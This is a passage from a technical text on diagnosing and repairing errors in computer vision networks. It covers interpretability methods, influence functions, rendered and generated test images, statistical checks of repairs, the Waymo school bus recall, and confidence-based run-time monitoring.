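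$$IoU_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The unit gets the highest-scoring concept as its label if the score is above 0.04. This is a low threshold, since at 0.04 the two sets of regions share only 4 percent of the area they cover together.

Human raters checked the labels on units that people had already been able to describe. In the last convolutional layer of a small network for recognising places, they accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of the labels written by people, but in the first layer they accepted only 37 percent of the automatic labels. Labels can also be ambiguous. The software called one unit "crosswalk", while a person had described it as "horizontal lines". That difference would matter in a driving system, because a unit for horizontal lines might also respond to a fence.

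A unit's label doesn't show that the network uses the unit. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network used its units by forcing them to output zero. The network sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer, the four that mattered most for "ski resort" were labeled snow, mountain, house and tree. Without these four, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64.0 percent, where guessing would give 50. Without the top 20, it fell to 53.5 percent, while accuracy over all 365 classes hardly changed.

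To trace an error, the researchers then added a disturbance to a photograph of a ski resort, too faint for people to notice, that made the network classify it as a bedroom. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and units for things such as beds became active even though the photograph showed no such things. These changes explain the wrong answer in terms a person can follow, but the researchers had caused the error themselves and knew what to look for.

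The units in some networks are hard to name. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected more than 120,000 human responses about 767 units in nine networks for *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). Participants saw pictures that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014, although some were much larger and trained on far more data. An engineer therefore can't count on better networks being easier to diagnose by examining their units.

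Feature visualisation is another way to find out what a unit represents. Software starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until the unit is as active as possible. The resulting pictures can look like dog faces or wheels. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks that produced arbitrary visualisations unrelated to how their units behaved on real photographs. They also found that ordinary networks process these artificial pictures quite differently from photographs. A visualisation can suggest what a unit does, but the engineer still has to check this on real images.

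### Directions for human concepts

A concept may correspond to a direction rather than a single unit. A direction is a particular pattern of increases and decreases across all the activations in a layer. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, a method that finds such directions from examples.

To test whether a network relies on stripes to recognise zebras, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and random photographs for comparison. As few as 30 photographs of a concept can be enough. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two groups by their activations in a chosen layer. The direction $v$ at right angles to its boundary points from "not striped" towards "striped". The network's sensitivity to stripes on a picture $x$ is then

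$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

where $f(x)$ stands for the layer's activations and $h$ for the "zebra" score that the rest of the network computes from them. If a layer had only two activations, with a gradient of (2, −1) and a concept direction of (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity would be 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. A small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score.

The method outputs the share of zebra pictures with positive sensitivity. Even a meaningless set of photographs gives some direction, so the analyst repeats the procedure with different random photographs, typically 500 times, and keeps the concept only if the results consistently differ from 0.5.

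Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The network often graded mild cases as moderate. TCAV showed that microaneurysms, small bulges in the blood vessels, influenced its "mild" grade more than an eye specialist thought they should. The specialist wanted to make the network rely less on microaneurysms for that grade. The engineers now had a suspected cause they could describe in medical terms, but they would have to change the network to show that the microaneurysms caused the errors.

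TCAV has other limits. The score is the fraction of pictures with a positive sensitivity, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every picture scores 1. The direction also captures whatever the example photographs have in common. When the researchers used photographs of chief executives as a concept and sorted pictures of stripes by it, pinstripes ranked highest, probably because of the executives' suits. Most importantly, the analyst has to choose the concept, so TCAV is little help in finding a shortcut that nobody suspects.

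### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network trained on the activations of the network under investigation. It finds directions in those activations without being given a list of concepts. It is based on the idea that a layer can represent more concepts than it has units, by using a different combination of activations for each, and that only a few of these concepts are present in any one picture.

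The autoencoder takes a list of activations $h$ and turns it into a longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from $z$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}) \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training adjusts the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ to minimise the loss

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

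The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second term, the sum of the entries of $z$, pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. A feature is one entry of $z$ and the pattern of activations it adds to the reconstruction. If only two features are active, at 2 and 0.5, the reconstruction is twice the first pattern plus half the second, plus a constant. People name a feature by looking at the images, or parts of images, that activate it most.

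In *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six layers of a network that outlines tumours in medical scans. Each autoencoder turned 768 activations into 1,536 features. Some features matched parts of the anatomy that people had outlined, and two radiologists agreed with all the feature names they were shown. In one prostate scan that the network outlined wrongly, the features for two zones of the prostate were active, as in a successful case, but the "tumour" feature was barely active. In general, failed cases had fewer active features, and those features were more weakly active.

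The tumour feature did not activate, although the network apparently registered the surrounding anatomy, which narrows the possible causes of the error. But poor image contrast, for instance, could have both kept the feature inactive and made the outline inaccurate. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method records which concepts occur but does not show what causes what.

In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) report a similar pattern for CLIP, the pair of networks that matches images with text. They divided features into those tied to particular classes and those that occur across many classes, such as features for image style. Of the 1,000 features most often active when CLIP was right, 703 were tied to a class, compared with 586 of the 1,000 most often active when it misclassified ordinary images. In one example, CLIP labelled a distorted picture of a truck "automobile". When the researchers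 set the features associated with automobiles to zero, the label changed to "truck". But weakening the evidence for a wrong class will often leave another class with the highest score, so one such success shows little about how the error arose.

Many features don't have an obvious name. Ma, Liu and Zhu inspected the most strongly activated 5 percent of the 49,152 features in an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The top ten images shared a concept consistent with a class for only 18.6 percent of these features. Additional training to predict errors raised this to 25.5 percent. The criterion is strict, because a feature for a colour or texture could be meaningful without belonging to any class. Still, an engineer who traces an error to a feature may find that nobody can describe it.

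Language models can write the descriptions, but the same difficulty arises. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gave a language model captions of image patches and a feature's activation on each patch, scaled from 0 to 10. One feature had an activation of 5 on a patch of grass and 6 on a patch of cloudy sky. It might represent outdoor backgrounds, or something people have no word for.

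Researchers can test whether features matter by changing them. Chen, Li and Peng (2026) did this in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* with the Waterbirds pictures, on which a classifier built on CLIP recognised only 48 percent of water birds against land backgrounds. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a tool related to the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations of one layer, whereas a transcoder learns to reproduce a layer's computation, so its weights also show how earlier features influence later ones.

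The researchers identified the features the classifier used on pictures with water backgrounds and those it used on pictures with land backgrounds. They assumed that features in both groups described the bird, and replaced the activation of each remaining feature with its average. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in percent.

| Features neutralised | Water birds over land | Land birds over land |
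|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 98 |
| Background features from a sparse autoencoder | 53 | 99 |
| Background features from a transcoder | 71 | 95 |
| The same number of random active features | 22 | 100 |

The transcoder result is good evidence that background features caused many of the errors, because neutralising them corrected the answers and neutralising random features made things worse. The ordinary sparse autoencoder helped much less, even with the same number of features and the same selection procedure. The researchers knew from the start that the background was the problem, and had pictures sorted by background.

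Researchers also searched for unknown shortcuts by looking for features that strongly influence a class but rarely appear in its pictures. They found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which earlier researchers had found by other means.

Sparse autoencoders are also used on models that answer questions about images. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) examines false alarms from a model that checks construction sites for the risk of machinery striking someone. It attributes them to learned associations between things that occur together, which outweigh the visual evidence of where those things are. To find out whether single features represented a worker, an excavator or the spatial relation between them, the researchers selected features on one part of the data and tested them on another. This precaution is as necessary here as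 in the search for error slices, because with thousands of features to choose from, some would match any label by chance.

### Agents that run experiments

Labels based on a unit's most activating images are only hypotheses, and testing them by hand takes a long time. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, a vision-language model equipped with software tools, to automate the testing. A user gives MAIA a network and a question, such as what a particular unit responds to, and it returns a written description.

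MAIA usually starts by retrieving the 15 images in a large collection that most activate the unit. It then writes short programs to test explanations. If the images show dogs with bow ties, it can generate an image of a child with a bow tie, or edit a picture to replace the bow tie with a plain shirt, and measure the unit's activation each time. It revises its description until it fits the results. Human judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of human experts in 53 percent of comparisons on artificial units whose function the researchers had chosen.

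The researchers also used MAIA on a network that had learned to recognise four dog breeds partly by their backgrounds. On test pictures with different backgrounds, its accuracy was 73.1 percent. They had MAIA test 50 informative units from the network's final layer, and it kept the 22 it judged to respond to a breed regardless of the background. A new final step trained on these alone, with the same unbalanced training pictures, was 83.7 percent accurate. Accuracy was 70.5 percent with 22 random units and 75.7 percent with 22 chosen by a standard statistical method. So MAIA's experiments separated units that depended on the background from units that didn't.

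*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) describes a successor called SAIA, which investigates a model's outputs instead of its units. SAIA tests each conclusion by generating new pictures with and without the suspected attribute. If the model's scores don't differ as predicted, SAIA starts another round of experiments. It concluded that YOLOv8, a detector trained for driving scenes, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. If this is right, the detector should miss pedestrians more often when they cross elsewhere, which engineers could check on ordinary video.

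To measure SAIA's reliability, the researchers built 130 models with known weaknesses, for example by lowering a bird detector's score whenever there was no beach. An AI judge preferred SAIA's descriptions of strong weaknesses to those of competing methods in only about 60 percent of comparisons. In a further test on models with two weaknesses, SAIA identified both in four of five models that required two attributes together, such as a wooden bench on a beach. When either attribute was enough, it found both in only one of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first. Real networks may well have several shortcuts for the same class, so an agent's report of one cause doesn't rule out others.

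Some problems affect the whole approach. Every unit has some images that activate it most, even if it has no clear function, and *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) criticises MAIA and similar methods for overlooking this. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may reproduce published findings from memory or by informed guessing. A language model could guess that pedestrians go with crosswalks before running any experiment, though SAIA's tests on new pictures give some protection against this. Image generators also sometimes fail to make the requested edit. Rott Shaham and colleagues say people still need to supervise MAIA, partly because it tends to favour its first hypothesis and draw conclusions from too few images.

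Cost limits how many units an agent can examine. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports spending about $65 on MAIA's descriptions of 100 units in ResNet-50, including repeats for about ten units that got no description the first time. At that price, describing all 49,152 features of the CLIP autoencoder would cost about $32,000. *AnyBottle* (2026) suggests first selecting a few relevant features and using the agent only on those.

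### Networks that must name concepts first

Developers can build concepts into a network instead of searching for them once it is finished. A concept bottleneck model predicts a set of named concepts, then bases its answer only on those predictions. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested this on knee X-rays and photographs of birds. The X-ray models predicted ten findings that doctors use to assess arthritis, and graded its severity from them. The bird models predicted 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and identified the species from them. The models were about as accurate as ordinary networks.

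Suppose such a model grades a knee as severely arthritic and a radiologist disagrees. The radiologist can compare the ten findings with the X-ray. If the model has wrongly reported a narrow joint space, the radiologist can correct that value and have the model recompute the grade. If the new grade is right, the wrong finding caused the error. If all ten findings were already right, the error came from the step from findings to grade. Konforti and colleagues relied on this distinction in CB-SLICE.

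The distinction becomes unreliable if information leaks past the concepts. The model usually passes on a score between 0 and 1 for each concept, and the exact score can carry information unrelated to the concept. Suppose two species lack red wings, but the model tends to score "red wings" at 0.05 for one and 0.15 for the other because of their usual backgrounds. The second step can learn to tell the species apart by this difference. If the model then errs on a bird with an unusual background, every concept looks right and the engineer blames the second step, although the background caused the error.

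Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated the leak with handwritten digits. They used only two concepts, whether a digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. Given only the scores for these concepts, a model could distinguish odd digits from even ones more accurately than chance, including among digits that were neither 4 nor 5.

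The risk depends on how developers train the model. If they train both steps together, the first step can learn to put useful extra information into the scores. If they train the second step separately on the true concept labels, it can't learn to use that information because the labels don't contain it. Separate training may reduce accuracy somewhat when the listed concepts are not enough for the task.

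A concept prediction can also be right for the wrong reason. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used attribution methods to show that what the concept predictions depended on did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. This can happen with the bird data because every training photograph of a species has the same concept labels, even if the bird's wings are out of sight. A network can therefore learn to recognise the species first and derive the wing colour from it, although it was designed to predict the concepts first and use them to identify the species.

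### Tracing an error to training examples

An engineer who knows which feature misled a network may still not know how the network came to rely on it. Influence functions address this by estimating how the network's error on a test image would change if a particular training example had been missing. Retraining the network without each example in turn would measure this change directly, but for ImageNet this would take more than a million training runs.

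Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. Training looks for weights at which the average loss over $n$ examples is lowest. Removing one example $z$ shifts this lowest point slightly, and calculus gives an estimate of the shift. The resulting change in the loss on a test image $z_{test}$ is approximately

$$\Delta L(z_{test}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(z_{test})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

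The two gradients $\nabla L$ describe how the loss on each example changes with the weights. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the average loss curves around its lowest point. A negative result means that removing the training example would lower the test loss, so the example contributed to the error.

For example, suppose a model with one weight predicts the same distance $\theta$ for every pedestrian, and its training labels are 2, 4 and 9 metres. With the loss $(\theta - y)^2/2$ for a label $y$, training gives the average, 5 metres. For a test pedestrian at 3 metres, the loss is 2 and its gradient is 5 − 3 = 2. The gradient for the 9-metre label is 5 − 9 = −4, and $H$ is 1. For removing that label, the formula gives a change in test loss of 2 × (−4) / 3, or about −2.7. Actually removing it lowers the prediction to 3 metres and the test loss to 0, a change of −2. The estimate is too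 large, but its sign is correct: the 9-metre label is harmful.

Koh and Liang tested the method on an error with a known cause, using hospital records instead of images. They removed from the training data most of the children who had not been readmitted to hospital. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the model wrongly predicted readmission for many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four children had far larger influence scores than any other patient.

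The formula is harder to apply to large vision networks. For ResNet-50, $H$ would have about 650 trillion entries, so software has to approximate its effect. The formula also assumes that training stops exactly at a lowest point, which rarely happens. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones.

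TRAK, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) introduced in *TRAK*, makes the calculation practical for large networks. For each example, it computes the gradient of the network's output with respect to all the weights, then uses a random projection to compress these millions of numbers to a few thousand. The projection roughly preserves how similar the gradients are to one another. TRAK then treats the network as a simple linear classifier with the compressed gradients as inputs, for which a convenient formula exists. Leaving out some refinements, the influence of training example $i$ on the output for image $z$ is

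$$\tau_i(z) = \phi(z)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1 - p_i)$$

Here $\phi(z)$ and $\phi_i$ are the compressed gradients for the image and the training example, $\Phi$ contains those of all training examples, and $p_i$ is the network's confidence in the correct label of example $i$, so examples that the network already classifies with near certainty have little influence. Because chance affects what each network learns, TRAK averages the results over several networks trained on different random parts of the data.

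Park and colleagues tested the scores by using them to predict the outputs of networks trained on other random subsets. TRAK needed only a handful of trained networks to match methods that need thousands. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, used TRAK to find the training examples that most harmed a classifier's accuracy on its worst group. Removing these examples and retraining improved that accuracy, which is much stronger evidence of a cause than a list of suspicious images.

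An engineer who checks influence scores for single examples can still miss a shortcut. So many of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC had the photographer's tag that removing any one of them would have left the classifier almost unchanged. The engineer would have to notice that many of the most influential photographs share a tag, and then remove them as a group.

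## Testing a suspected cause and checking the repair

Suppose an image classifier often fails to recognise coffee mugs in photographs of kitchens, and most of these mugs have their handles turned away from the camera. The cause may be the clutter behind the mugs or their pose, and more photographs of the same kind won't show which. To find out, an engineer has to change each one while keeping the other fixed.

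### Rendered scenes

Computer graphics make this possible because the software controls every part of a scene. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that combines 3D models of objects with a choice of backgrounds, poses, distances and surface textures. The tool renders the combinations, runs a network on each picture and records which ones the network gets right.

The researchers examined ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. When they kept an object's shape but gave it the skin of an animal such as a zebra or a crocodile, accuracy fell by 90 to 95 percent on pictures the network had got right. They also placed a mug against 408 backgrounds. The network did worst in indoor and city scenes and best against skies, fields and mountains, although it should have done best indoors, where people use mugs, if it relied on familiar context. Backgrounds with more edges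 tended to produce more errors, so clutter explains the result better than context does, although busy backgrounds may also differ from plain ones in other ways.

Some errors occur only when two conditions are combined. The network was generally good at recognising an orange at double zoom, but failed at that zoom in one well-lit mountain landscape. Someone who varied only the zoom or only the background could miss this error.

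Leclerc and colleagues also tested whether the network relied on a mug's contents to recognise it. They suspected this because the network recognised the rendered mug less often when the inside was visible, and mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain coffee. They filled the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The network gave the same answer for every mixture at only 20.7 percent of the viewpoints. Adding water to the coffee shifted its answers towards "bucket", and adding milk shifted them towards "cup" or "pill bottle". One researcher went from the suspicion to this result in less than a day.

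However, the network recognised this mug only 13.4 percent of the time even in a simple pose on a white background, compared with 42 percent for ImageNet's photographs of mugs. When a network barely recognises an object, almost any alteration may change its output. Changing something irrelevant, such as the colour of the table, would show how much of the instability is due to the liquid.

The researchers recreated rendered scenes in a real room to test whether the network's errors on renderings also occur in reality. For each object, they chose five renderings that the network had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified, arranged the real object in the same way and photographed it. In 85 percent of cases, the network either classified both the rendering and the photograph correctly or misclassified both, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Results were less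 reliable for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill, perhaps because their surfaces are hard to render.

### Counting the flips

In the kitchen example, the engineer could render 200 mugs against a plain wall, each with its handle visible. Every picture gets two altered copies, one with a kitchen behind the mug and one with the handle out of sight. Suppose the network gives these results:

| Change | Right both times | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong both times |
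|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wall to kitchen | 150 | 31 | 7 | 12 |
| Handle visible to hidden | 170 | 11 | 9 | 10 |

The network recognises 181 of the original mugs, 157 of those in kitchens and 179 of those with hidden handles. Only the pairs with different results show whether a change does more harm than good. If the kitchen made no difference on average, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The chance of at least 31 harmful flips among 38 would then be

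$$P(X \ge 31) = \frac{1}{2^{38}}\sum_{k=31}^{38}\binom{38}{k} \approx 0.00006$$

If hiding the handle made no difference, there would be a 41 percent chance of at least 11 harmful flips among 20, so the result is consistent with a harmless change. This comparison is McNemar's test.

The result for the handle doesn't prove that pose is irrelevant. With 200 pairs, the 95 percent range for the kitchen is a loss of about 6 to 18 percentage points of accuracy. For the handle, it is from a gain of about 3 points to a loss of about 5. The engineer should also render the mugs with both changes at once. If the two effects add up, accuracy will be about 77.5 percent. If it drops to 50 percent, a hidden handle matters, but mainly in kitchens.

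When a test uses only the network's known errors, even a meaningless change will seem to help, because no answer can flip from right to wrong. Suppose changing the background to a plain wall corrects 26 of 40 errors, and changing it to a different but equally cluttered kitchen corrects 9. The engineer can credit the plain wall with only 17 of the 26 corrections.

### Generated and edited photographs

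An image generator needs only a description of a scene, whereas rendering requires a 3D model of everything in it. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, used an image generator to test a ResNet-50. They had to generate about 1.4 million pictures of a fly to get 20 that the network classified as a bee. A second model wrote captions for these errors, such as a fly in focus, on a yellow flower, against a blurred green background. The researchers then tested each part of a caption separately by generating new pictures from that part.

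The flower made the most difference. When "it is on a flower" was added to the description, the network labelled 0.72 percent of the flies as bees, 497 times as many as before. It labelled crayfish in nets as chain-link fences in 1.73 percent of pictures, more than 3,000 times as often as crayfish in general.

These ratios look overwhelming because the first rates were so close to zero. With real photographs from an image search, the network misclassified two of 30 flies on flowers as bees, and none of 30 ordinary flies. If the flowers made no difference, two such errors would both fall in the flower group about a quarter of the time. The evidence for crayfish in nets was better, with errors rising from none to four. The researchers also tested images from two other generators. With DALL·E 2, the network misclassified nine of 30 flies on flowers as bees, and none of 30 ordinary flies. With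 Stable Diffusion, errors on flies rose only from one to two.

Changing the description changes more in the picture than the condition it names. Each picture of a fly on a flower shows a new fly, in new light and from a new angle, and photographers usually take such pictures from close up. The generator may also draw the wrong thing. One picture meant to show a saltshaker with a slice of lemon had a lemon but no saltshaker. Wiles and colleagues estimate that the generator drew the wrong object 1.45 percent of the time for unambiguous descriptions, twice the rate at which the network labeled flies on flowers as bees. If the generator drew a bee instead of a fly, the network's answer was right. Somebody therefore has to look at the pictures behind an effect this small.

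Generated pictures also differ from the photographs a network will encounter. The network misclassified 8 percent of ImageNet's flies but only 0.48 percent of the generated ones, probably because the generator draws typical, easy examples. It can also produce rare cases too often. About one crayfish in 10,000 is blue in nature, but 9 percent of the generated ones were. And the search can miss a stronger cause than the one it finds. It identified a green background as a cause of the network mistaking Persian cats for snow leopards, but the error was five times as common when the researchers put the cats in snow.

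Editing an existing photograph keeps more of it constant. Recent tools such as SAIA, the agent that found a driving detector's apparent reliance on crosswalks, compare pictures with and without a suspected attribute. But software that replaces the kitchen may also brighten the mug, smooth its outline or leave fine traces in the pixels. Networks can be sensitive to traces that people can't see, as the experiments with JPEG compression showed. To help detect such effects, the engineer makes a control edit, using the same software to replace the plain wall with another plain wall. If that causes as many harmful flips as the kitchen did, the editing is responsible.

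### Replay in a driving simulator

Developers of self-driving cars can also test a suspected cause on recordings. They feed the recorded camera, lidar and radar data into the software, confirm that it makes the same error, then change one thing and repeat the run.

Replaying a recorded drive works for testing perception because the road looks the same whatever label the software gives an object. It stops working once the software drives differently. If a new version brakes two seconds earlier than the car did, the recording still shows the road from where the car actually was. The developers then need a simulator that moves the car according to the software's decisions, calculates what its sensors would detect from the new position, and makes other road users react.

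Each of these calculations can differ from what happens on the road. Simulated lidar may produce cleaner outlines than a real sensor does in rain, and simulated drivers may be more patient than real ones. A sensible first check is to run the old software in the simulator. If it doesn't make the original error there, the new software's success there is only weak evidence that the repair works.

Replay can also show which stage an error came from. Suppose a car drives past a stopped school bus. The developers can bypass perception and give the planning software a correct list of objects, including the bus and its flashing lights. If the simulated car still drives on, a perception error can't be the only cause. If it stops, they should look for a perception error. The test is harder in a system that also passes embeddings from one stage to the next, because nobody can write down the correct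 embedding.

### Repairing the network

Once a test supports a suspected cause, developers can try to remove it. If a network treats flowers as evidence of bees, they can add training photographs of flies on flowers and of bees away from flowers. Generated photographs are cheaper, but if all the images of flies on flowers come from one generator, the network may learn to recognise artefacts left by the generator instead of the flies.

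Developers who can't get more photographs can change how much the existing ones count. If 950 training photographs show flies elsewhere and 50 show flies on flowers, the second group normally has little effect on training. Reweighting gives each of its photographs 19 times the weight, so that both groups count equally:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar{L}_{\text{flower}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar{L}_{\text{elsewhere}}$$

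Here $\bar{L}$ is the average loss in each group. The method only works if someone has already identified the groups, and it adds no new information about flies. A large network can reduce the loss by memorising the 50 photographs, which is consistent with Kumar's argument that networks fit exceptions individually. Developers can also use methods such as TRAK to trace harmful training examples and then remove them.

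Developers can also edit the trained network, for instance by neutralising the internal features that represent a background. In the Waterbirds experiment with a transcoder, this corrected many errors on water birds over land but caused a few new ones on land birds over water, so developers have to test the groups they didn't intend to change as well.

### Checking the repair

A repaired network that gets the known errors right may still have the original problem. Wiles and colleagues collected 12,332 generated pictures that one ResNet-50 had misclassified, then trained a second one the same way with a different random seed. The second network misclassified 78 percent of them. Retraining without any repair therefore corrected 22 percent of the errors, because chance affects which images a network gets wrong. Developers who retrain a network on better data may credit the new data with corrections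 that would have happened anyway, unless they also retrain one on the old data for comparison.

Developers usually have few known cases to test. If a repaired system passes 12 out of 12 recorded cases, its true error rate in such situations could still be as high as 22 percent, by the same calculation as for a test without errors. Even this bound assumes that the 12 cases are a random sample, but the developers probably used them to design the repair.

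A better check repeats the paired test on new material. In the kitchen example, the engineer would render mugs in kitchens that played no part in the repair. Suppose the repaired network recognises every mug in the old photographs, but in 200 new pairs the kitchen still turns 29 right answers wrong and only 8 wrong answers right. The network has then learned the old photographs, and clutter still causes errors. If the kitchen instead changes about as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong, the repair has probably worked for that cause.

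The same error can have a second cause that the repair didn't address. This is especially likely when developers define the problem by its outcome, such as a car passing a school bus.

### Waymo's school bus recall

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while students were getting off. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

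Waymo explained the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted on 10 December. Its cars are designed to avoid obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September had changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Cars that were stopping or had stopped for a school bus could then classify themselves as obstructing it and drive on. Waymo's engineers identified this in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. The company tested a correction and installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized clearing the way over remaining stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from the defect.

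According to this account, the fault was in prediction and planning. The cars had responded to the bus before they drove on, and Waymo names no perception error, although it left the form's cause field blank.

According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

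Another incident followed on 12 January 2026. Accident investigators at the NTSB published the initial facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

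The assistant's answer was wrong, but the car may have asked because its perception system had not reliably recognised the signals, or only because Waymo's cars ask for confirmation as a precaution. In either case, correcting how a car weighs the risk of obstructing a bus would not prevent it from acting on a person's wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports that the agency is also investigating an incident on 25 March.

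On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to formally review whether the recall had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents. Except for the wrong answer in January, neither agency has disclosed whether perception, planning or remote assistance was at fault in them.

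The correction may still have helped. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and almost a year passed between then and the query. If 40 percent of the incidents happened in those nine weeks and 60 percent in the following year, the weekly rate would have fallen by about three quarters, before allowing for school holidays and changes in how much the cars drove. NHTSA is keeping the total confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026), so people outside the investigation can't do this calculation with the real figures. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, but a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

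A fairer test of the correction would count how often cars still drive on because their software classifies them as obstructing a bus. If that number is zero, the correction fixed the error it was meant to fix, and the remaining incidents have other causes. Waymo could count these cases in its own recordings.

Developers can also restrict a system's use until they have a repair. Waymo did this in 2026 after finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, it tightened the weather limits on where the cars could operate and updated their maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. Wilson (2026) reports in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* that Austin officials asked for a similar restriction near schools when students get on and off buses, but that Waymo declined.

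## Warning signs from the network itself during operation

Once a system is in use, nobody labels its inputs, so a run-time monitor has to assess each output without a correct answer for comparison. The evidence that requires the least extra computation comes from values the network already produces, such as its confidence, embedding and internal activations. A monitor turns some of these values into a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

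Researchers rate such scores on labelled images by their AUC, usually called AUROC. Here it is the chance that a correct output gets a better score than a wrong one, so random scores give 0.5.

### Confidence and calibration

The simplest score is the network's softmax confidence in the label it has chosen. A network is calibrated if this number matches how often it is right. *Knowing When to Answer* (2026) defines this as a property of groups: outputs with confidence $p$ have accuracy $p$ on average. To measure how far a network falls short, developers sort test outputs into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

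$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert acc_b - conf_b \rvert$$

$n_b$ is the number of outputs in bin $b$, and $n$ is the total. The table shows results for a hypothetical classifier on 1,000 test images.

| Confidence | Outputs | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 700 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 |

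The calibration error is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.07, or 0.074. The classifier makes 175 errors, 70 of them with confidence above 0.9. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever confidence fell below 0.9 would miss those 70 errors and raise false alarms on 195 correct outputs.

Developers often reduce calibration error by temperature scaling, which divides all of the network's scores by one constant before softmax. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 give a top confidence of 0.867 without scaling and 0.665 when divided by 2. Temperature scaling helps someone who reads the confidence as a probability, but it does little for a monitor. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, say that it leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged. This is exactly true with two classes, but with more, some images can change places in the ranking, because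 the constant affects an image with one strong rival class differently from an image with many weak ones.

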